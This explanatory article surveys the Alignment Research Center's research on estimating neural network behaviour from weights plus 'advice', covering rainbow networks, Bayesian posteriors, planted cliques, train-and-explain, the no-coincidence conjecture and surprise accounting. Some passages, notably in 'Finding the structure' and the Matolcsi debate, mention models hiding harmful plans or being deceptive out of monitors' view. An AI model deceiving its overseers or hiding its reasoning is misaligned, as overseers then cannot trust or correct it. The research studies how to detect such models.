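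They state that trained weights are statistically distinguishable from Gaussian draws. To see how close the weights come, they removed the estimated covariance from each matrix and compared the resulting spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In layers 2, 4 and 6, respectively, 2%, 4% and 8% of eigenvalues fell outside the predicted range. A random matrix of this size would have almost none. But before they removed the covariance, the share in layer 6 was over 25%, so the covariance accounts for most of the visible structure.

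### The initial draw inside a rainbow network

The same networks show how training can produce a structured distribution. Guth and colleagues followed the weights of each neuron along the main directions of the final covariance. Training stretched the weights along these directions, by the same factor for every neuron, and changed little else. To a good approximation, the trained matrix was

$$W=W_0\,\hat C^{1/2},$$

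with $W_0$ the initial weights. One can almost recover the initial weights by undoing the stretch.

This helps to explain why splitting the weights into $W_0$ and a change Δ*W* causes trouble. If training stretches the weights by a factor *a* along one direction *e*, where *e* has length 1, the change is

$$\Delta W=(a-1)\,W_0\,e\,e^\top.$$

This has rank one but contains $W_0$, like the update in the linear recurrent network. In the new description, the structured component is just *a* and *e*, and one can replace $W_0$ with a fresh draw as long as the next layer adjusts to it. Guth and colleagues observed training work this way only in scattering networks that started from Gaussian weights, and they did not prove that it always does.

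The covariances also need a short description. For a layer with *n* inputs, a covariance matrix has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 free entries, about half as many as a square weight matrix. In a smaller network with three hidden layers of width 128, about 30 directions were enough to preserve the accuracy. In the seven-layer networks, the main directions of variation in a layer's inputs worked nearly as well as the best possible directions, especially in the earlier layers. The distribution for one layer can therefore be described partly in terms of the layers before it, which takes few bits.

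### From a distribution to an estimate

To estimate the expected output of a particular network, an estimator must use the network's actual weights as well as a good distribution over them. It can use the distribution to decide which terms to ignore. Guth and colleagues prove that all sufficiently wide networks drawn from the same rainbow model compute nearly the same function. However, their bound on the mean squared difference shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the width, so a network would have to be at least 10,000 times wider to reduce the bound tenfold. They think the true rate is better, but a useful estimate needs squared errors closer to $n^{-2}$.

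Work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on a simpler problem suggests that this will not be easy. The task is to estimate the probability that a random vector *x* has a non-negative inner product with each of *k* given vectors, which equals the probability that a single ReLU layer outputs all zeros. ARC reports a mechanistic algorithm that is competitive with sampling when the given vectors point in uniformly random directions. The algorithm builds a polynomial approximation by adding one vector at a time.

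ARC also believes, subject to some details, that it can handle vectors drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance $aI+b\mu\mu^\top$, which has one special direction. At the end of 2025, it had no general solution for Gaussians with arbitrary covariance. A rainbow network has dozens of special directions in each of its stacked layers.

### Training as conditioning

Another candidate for the structured distribution comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from the distribution of the initial weights, called the prior, and conditions on fitting the training data. The result is the posterior. In lecture slides, Louis (2025) gives the simplest version, for the functions *f* that a network can express and training data *S*:

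$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S\mid f)$ is 1 if *f* fits all the data and 0 otherwise. One could sample from this posterior by drawing random networks until one of them fits. The description of the distribution is then the initial distribution together with the training data, and knowing it saves log₂(1/*P*(*S*)) bits, where *P*(*S*) is the chance that a random network fits.

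In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, one participant thought that ARC knew how to extend a version of its result to Bayesian learning on a small set of examples. A weak form of the claim follows directly from the theorems of Wu and colleagues. If the squared error averaged over random networks is ε², then its average over only those networks that fit the data is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{P(S)}.$$

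The networks that fit make up a fraction *P*(*S*) of the total, so even if they accounted for all of the error, their average error could not be higher than this.

With ten yes-or-no labels that behave like coin tosses, *P*(*S*) is 1/1,024, so the squared error grows by a factor of at most 1,024. For fixed examples, *P*(*S*) approaches a constant as the network gets wider, so the error still shrinks at the same rate. The same argument applies to the best of a million randomly drawn networks, for which the factor is at most a million.

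The bound gets worse quickly as the training set grows. At width 256, tracking one more order of cumulants reduces the squared error by a factor of about 256, or 2⁸, which compensates for eight labels. A thousand labels would require 125 extra orders, far more than is feasible. The true error may be much smaller, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which training selects the networks where the estimate is least accurate. The claim is correct for a handful of examples, but this argument cannot establish it for realistic training sets.

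A large dataset is less of a problem if a simple rule generated its labels. Any network that computes the rule fits every example, so *P*(*S*) is at least the chance that a random network computes the rule, regardless of the number of examples. The forum post *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* argues that functions with small circuits need little data under Bayesian learning, for certain scalings of the prior and with other caveats. If the prior probability of these functions stays above a fixed level as the width grows, the bound holds for datasets of any size. But a circuit that takes 1,000 bits to describe could make the factor as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so this matters only for extremely wide networks.

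Ordinary training samples from the posterior in one simple case, but not in general. In that case, the hidden weights are fixed, the output weights start as independent Gaussians of equal variance, and gradient descent adjusts only the output weights until the squared error on the training data is zero. Gradient descent then moves the output weights to the exact solution nearest their starting point. It changes them only in directions that the data determines and keeps their initial random values in all other directions, exactly as conditioning a Gaussian does.

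Once the hidden layers learn too, there is no such guarantee. A commenter on the forum post asked whether the result covered the exclusive-or of 1,000 input bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The reply was that it did, for Bayesian learning. Gradient descent would probably struggle, because any function that ignores even one of the bits is uncorrelated with the answer on random inputs. For functions like this exclusive-or, the posterior would describe weights that ordinary training is unlikely to find.

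### How freely pretrained weights can vary

If trained weights are a typical draw from some distribution, other draws should work about as well. For large language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, ICML 2026). Gan and Isola took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, added independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.005 to the weights, and measured how often the noisy copies did better than the original on various tasks.

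The share of noisy copies that outperformed the original rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most copies outperformed it. However, across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, copies that improved on one task tended to get worse on others, and this tendency was also stronger in larger models.

In a layer with 2,048 inputs, weights of the usual size $1/\sqrt n$ would be about 0.022, so the noise is almost a quarter as large as a typical weight. Specifying a weight to that precision takes about two bits, whereas such models usually store it in 16. Much of the detail in the weights is therefore not needed for good performance. But the distribution is still centred on the full set of pretrained weights, so it is not yet a structured one. At two bits per weight, the centre of a model with 3 billion weights still takes 6 billion bits to describe.

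The freedom also depends on training. Gan and Isola pretrained small MLPs to continue simple curves and then added noise to their weights. Without pretraining, the noise barely changed the predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curves, the noisy copies continued the same curve in many different ways, but after pretraining only on straight lines they varied little. Gan and Isola say in their conference abstract that useful variants are rare around small or insufficiently trained models, so one should not expect the same freedom early in training.

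Which draw one gets matters even in large models. Gan and Isola made 3,000 noisy copies of a 3-billion-weight model, kept the 50 that did best on training questions, and combined their answers to grade-school mathematics problems by vote. The group scored 86.7%. Of this, 12.3 percentage points came from problems the original model had got wrong, and 19.0 from problems it had answered correctly but in a format the strict checker rejected. Voting accounts for part of the gain, since it also improved the results of other training methods.

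The 50 chosen copies differ from the discarded ones only in their random noise, and specifying which copies were chosen takes about 600 bits. An estimator given the centre and the size of the noise, but not the particular draw, would return the same estimate for all 3,000 copies.

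## Finding the structure

Whoever picked the 50 best noisy copies can easily write down which ones they chose, but someone who receives only the finished weights may have no practical way to work out what selection took place. An algorithm that looks for the structured component could face the same difficulty if it sees only the finished weights and not the training that produced them.

### Planted structure

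Computer scientists study this difference through the planted clique problem. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every pair. In a random graph with a million vertices, where each pair has an edge with probability ½, the largest clique usually has 33 vertices. To plant a larger one, we choose 200 vertices at random and add all the missing edges between them.

A clique this large would not arise by chance, and it has a short description. Listing its vertices takes about 2,700 bits but saves the 19,900 bits needed to specify the edges between them. Given the list, a computer can verify the clique almost instantly.

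Finding the clique is much harder without the planter's list of its vertices. Planting it adds about 10,000 edges, but the total number of edges in such a graph typically varies by about 350,000. Each vertex in the clique gains about 100 neighbours, but the number of neighbours already varies by about 500 between vertices. The clique would need about 1,000 vertices, the square root of a million, to pass the spectral threshold. Trying every group of 40 vertices would reveal it, but there are about 10¹⁹² such groups. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding cliques that grow like $N^{0.4}$ in a graph with *N* vertices. Many computer scientists believe that none exists, but they have no proof.

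Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that a neural network's weights can also hide how the network works in the worst case.

Ordinary training leaves some structure that is easy to see in the singular values, and it is not designed to hide any. But a safety method should also work when structure is harder to find. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 survey, Winer argues that this requires monitoring training and recording structure as it enters the weights. Whenever the model learns a new fact, the estimator's advice should be updated to include it. Otherwise the model could base a harmful plan on a fact missing from the advice.

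### Explaining while training

As stated so far, the matching sampling principle is only a claim that useful advice exists. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center also gives a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm must produce the advice.

A training algorithm *T* turns a random seed *s* into weights *T*(*s*). The seed supplies all the randomness in training, including the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. An explaining algorithm *E* receives the same seed and writes advice *E*(*s*), taking at most a constant factor longer than *T*. The estimator *G* then receives the weights, the advice, a random context *c* and a tolerance ε. It has about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its estimates must satisfy

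$$\mathbb E_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_{T(s)}(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_{T(s)}(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. Both sides are averages over seeds, so the estimate could still be poor for an unlucky training run.

As before, the random context stops the explainer from simply writing the answer into the advice.

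According to the principle, a single estimator works for all training algorithms on a given architecture, but each training algorithm can have its own explainer. If *T* plants a clique, *E* can use the seed to find the vertices *T* chose. The principle doesn't give a method for constructing the explainer, so somebody would have to write one for gradient descent.

If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. ARC also expects the explainer to need no more memory than training does, so it could not simply store everything that happens during training.

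A complete account of training can be short but useless as advice. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed determines all its weights, but recovering them means repeating the entire training run. Winer suggests the advice may have to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

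### The inductive step

In ARC's comparison with a proof by induction, the inductive step is a rule for updating the advice. Each time gradient descent changes the weights slightly, the explainer uses the same examples and gradients to change the advice. If the advice starts out good enough, and each update keeps it as good for the new weights as it was for the old ones, it will still be good enough at the end of training. ARC has not published such a rule for general networks.

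The simplest rule adds every change to a list, but at width 256 with batches of 36, the list would contain more numbers than the weight matrix after four steps. A practical rule therefore has to combine new changes with old ones and discard detail that no longer matters.

The rule also has to keep errors from building up. If every update increased the squared error of the estimate by 0.1%, 10,000 steps would multiply it by about 22,000.

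### A network with one trained layer

The first trained networks that ARC studied in this way have $n_0$ inputs and a single, very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons. The first layer's weights $w_j$ are random and stay fixed, while gradient descent trains the second layer's weights $v_j$. The output is ψ(*f*(*x*)), where ψ is another activation function and

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

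For ReLU neurons, the formula for one hidden layer gives the average of *f* exactly, whatever the second layer's weights are. The average of ψ(*f*) is harder to compute because it depends on the whole distribution of *f*. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, since for some choices of *v* the high-order cumulants it drops may be the largest.

ARC instead expands *f* in Hermite polynomials of all the inputs. The coefficients of degree *d* form a table with $n_0^d$ entries. With ReLU, the coefficients of degree 1 form a vector *b*, and those of degree 2 form a matrix *A*:

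$$b=\frac12\sum_j v_j w_j,\qquad A=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j v_j\,\frac{w_jw_j^\top}{|w_j|}.$$

The cumulants of *f* are sums of products of these tables. If *f* had no terms above degree 2, its variance and third cumulant would be

$$\kappa_2=|b|^2+2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2),\qquad \kappa_3=6\,b^\top A\,b+8\,\mathrm{tr}(A^3),$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. The term tr(*A*³) adds up $A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki}$ over all *i*, *j* and *k*, just as one counts triangles in a graph. The tables of higher degree contribute further products, so each cumulant is an infinite sum.

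The advice consists of the tables. ARC found that the advice has room for all the necessary tables as long as 1/ε² is less than $n_1$. For example, with 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tables up to degree 3 have about 1.01 million entries, roughly as many as the second layer has weights.

ARC believes that an explainer can learn the tables during training, and the vector *b* shows why this is plausible. A gradient step on one input *x* changes $v_j$ by $-\eta\delta\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$, where η is the learning rate and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to *f*. The vector *b* therefore changes by

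$$-\frac{\eta\delta}{2}\sum_j\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j\;\approx\;-\frac{\eta\delta\,n_1}{4n_0}\,x$$

if the first-layer weights have variance $1/n_0$. Computing the sum exactly takes about as long as running the network on *x*. The approximation replaces the sum with its average over random weights and takes only $n_0$ operations. The shortcut matters more for *A*, because the exact update would take about $n_0$ times as long as running the network.

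The remaining problem is to add up the infinite sums. The estimator has enough time to do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. If the layer is only large, the estimator needs a faster way to multiply the tables and recognise products too small to matter. A product can matter only if every table in it has a large operator norm, which measures how much the table can amplify its inputs. ARC therefore wants the algorithm to abandon a product as soon as it meets a table with a small norm. At the end of 2025, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution, and it did not know whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

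A solution would be an advance because it would work for a layer that training has changed. But training never changes the first layer, so this case avoids the hardest part of the proposed split, which is a random component that has been through training.

### Advice that the estimator cannot check

When training picks the best of many random networks, the explainer can describe this search to the estimator, but the estimator has to accept the description without checking it. Under ARC's rule, advice should include unusual features that training selected and leave out features that arose by accident.

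ARC would allow an estimator that trusts nothing to run longer by a factor of |θ|, the length of the weights in bits. To see where this comes from, suppose a network has *K* possible inputs and its outputs look like coin tosses, 0 or 1. Without further information, the best estimate of the average output is ½. There are $2^{|\theta|}$ possible settings of the weights. If each gives a different random function, the average furthest from ½ is off by about $\sqrt{1.4|\theta|}$ standard deviations. The squared error is then

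$$\frac{1.4\,|\theta|}{4K},$$

compared with ε²/4 for sampling. If *K* is larger than 1.4|θ|/ε², guessing ½ is accurate enough. If *K* is smaller, the estimator can check every input, which takes at most 1.4|θ|/ε² runs. That is about |θ| times as many as sampling needs. At 16 bits per weight, even a network with 328,000 weights has a |θ| of about five million, so the estimator would take millions of times longer. ARC doubts that anyone could afford this in practice.

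A developer who runs the explainer during training therefore has reason to trust the advice it produces, but someone who downloads both the weights and the advice from a stranger does not.

### Do surprising behaviours have reasons?

Advice can help only if there is some structure to point out when a simple estimate is badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this assumption as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

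The circuits have 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let *P* be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and a random output ends in *n* zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so if the outputs were random, we would expect about $2^n$ exceptions to *P*. For *n* = 10 that is 1,024, and the chance of having none is about $e^{-1024}$, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that only flips the last bit has the property, because it changes the final zero of each of these inputs to a one.

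The conjecture states that there is a fast algorithm *V* that checks a circuit together with an advice string. *V* accepts some string of reasonable length for every circuit with property *P*, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. The conjecture allows *V* to be wrong about the other 1% because an algorithm that was never wrong would provide short proofs for problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

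Even if the conjecture is true, the reason may be hard to find, though easy to check once found, like a planted clique. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who finds those versions unbelievable has a reason to doubt the original conjecture or the assumption.

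Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks. They first ask when a random network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Consider two inputs that produce values with correlation *k* at some neuron. If $a_m$ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation function, the correlation one layer later is

$$C(k)=\frac{\sum_m a_m^2\,m!\,k^m}{\sum_m a_m^2\,m!}$$

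in a very wide network. For ReLU, *C*(0) is 1/π, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer. It rises to 0.49 after the next layer and 0.60 after the one after that, and it approaches 1 in very deep networks. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU, so that its average over Gaussian inputs is zero, removes the constant term. Small correlations then shrink by a factor of about 0.73 per layer. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations die out in this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has zero mean. This covers tanh but not ordinary ReLU.

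Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with *n* inputs, *n* outputs and a depth proportional to log *n*. The surprising property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As in the original conjecture, a fast algorithm must accept some advice for every network with the property and reject all advice for 99% of random networks.

However, this property doesn't seem to be rare. A random output is entirely negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of such inputs among $2^n$ is 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, the chance that there are none is about 1/*e*, or 37%. The algorithm would have to accept advice for all of these networks, but under the conjecture it may do so for at most 1% of networks. Requiring only half of the output neurons to be negative would easily fix this, because the expected number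 of such inputs would then be $2^{n/2}$, and having none would be very surprising.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also note that their theorem establishes much weaker independence than is known for reversible circuits, and that matching the reversible-circuit result may require exponentially wide networks. They argue that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and one should expect to find them inside AI models.

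### Scoring an explanation

An explainer also needs a way to compare explanations. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes adding the unexplained detail in an explanation to the surprise that remains about the behaviour once we know the explanation, with both measured in bits. This resembles choosing a distribution by code length, but the aim is to explain a behaviour rather than all the weights.

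The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. It has two halves that use the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
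| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all the patterns included, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true and nothing remains to explain. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other as its negation, so there should be no better explanation to find.

The third row shows why finding explanations automatically could be difficult. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it barely improves the score until the pattern of ANDs and ORs is described too. A search that takes one small step at a time could easily miss it. ARC suggested using gradient descent, alongside training, to adjust the free parameters of a general explanation to minimize the total surprise.

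People have already written useful explanations by hand. Gabriel Wu wrote one for a small trained transformer that finds the largest number in a list. The estimates from his explanation were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the lower bounds other researchers had proved.

Some unusual patterns occur by chance, so not all of them need an explanation. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different patterns, and if each had a 1% chance of occurring, about ten would occur by luck. ARC expects explanations only for behaviour that is more surprising than such coincidences.

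### Disagreements about what to explain

The Alignment Research Center has publicised a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, about obstacles to its plans. He argues that a search for explanations must divide limited computing power among far too many things. A language model contains no deeper reason for following "Barack" with "Obama", but researchers need to know why it behaves well whenever someone asks it to. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory and never determine whether the model is deceptive.

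In the discussion that followed, a defender of the plan pointed out that gradient descent already solves a similar problem, since it determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from general rules without anyone specifying the split. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent devotes capacity to whatever improves performance. Explaining why a model is deceptive may not help to explain its performance, so something else would have to direct the search towards that explanation.

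Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to allocate capacity in this way. It now imagines a family of estimators $G_m(X\mid\pi)$, where *X* is the quantity to estimate, π is the advice and *m* is the amount of computation. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, a single explanation of about that size should help with all typical questions. The explanation leaves out unstructured detail, which the estimator handles by computing for longer.

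This makes the aim much clearer, but it makes the explainer's task harder because the explainer now has to capture all the structure that training creates. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look more ambitious. He also says that a choice remains about which facts to learn about real-world data. For example, no calculation from the weights can reveal how often people ask for help with homework.

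Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, used to reject a more basic part of the programme. ARC wanted a single language for explanations that combined logic with statistical assumptions, such as treating two quantities as independent. Vaintrob thought the deepest thing logic and statistical assumptions had in common was that simple models often work in both. In 2025, after a conversation with Aaronson, he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the idea completely.

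The no-coincidence principle changed Vaintrob's mind. Suppose a circuit's last output bit is always zero. This could be luck if the bit depends on only three inputs, since a random function of three bits is zero everywhere with probability 1/256. It could also be because the bit is 1 only when the circuit finds a counterexample to a mathematical statement that is true. Fully explaining such behaviour takes both statistics and proof. Vaintrob still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, because cryptography can hide the reasons for a circuit's behaviour and some true statements have no proof. He would like ARC to study particular systems and run more experiments.

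In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and the train-and-explain version depends on this second claim. His main evidence is that mathematicians have usually explained the patterns they found. This evidence seems limited, since some explanations took centuries and mathematicians can choose problems that look tractable.

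AlgZoo is a more direct test. It is a collection of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and some of the networks have only a few hundred weights. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said that ARC could not yet explain these networks and that doing so would be a huge milestone. He also said that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within six to twelve months.
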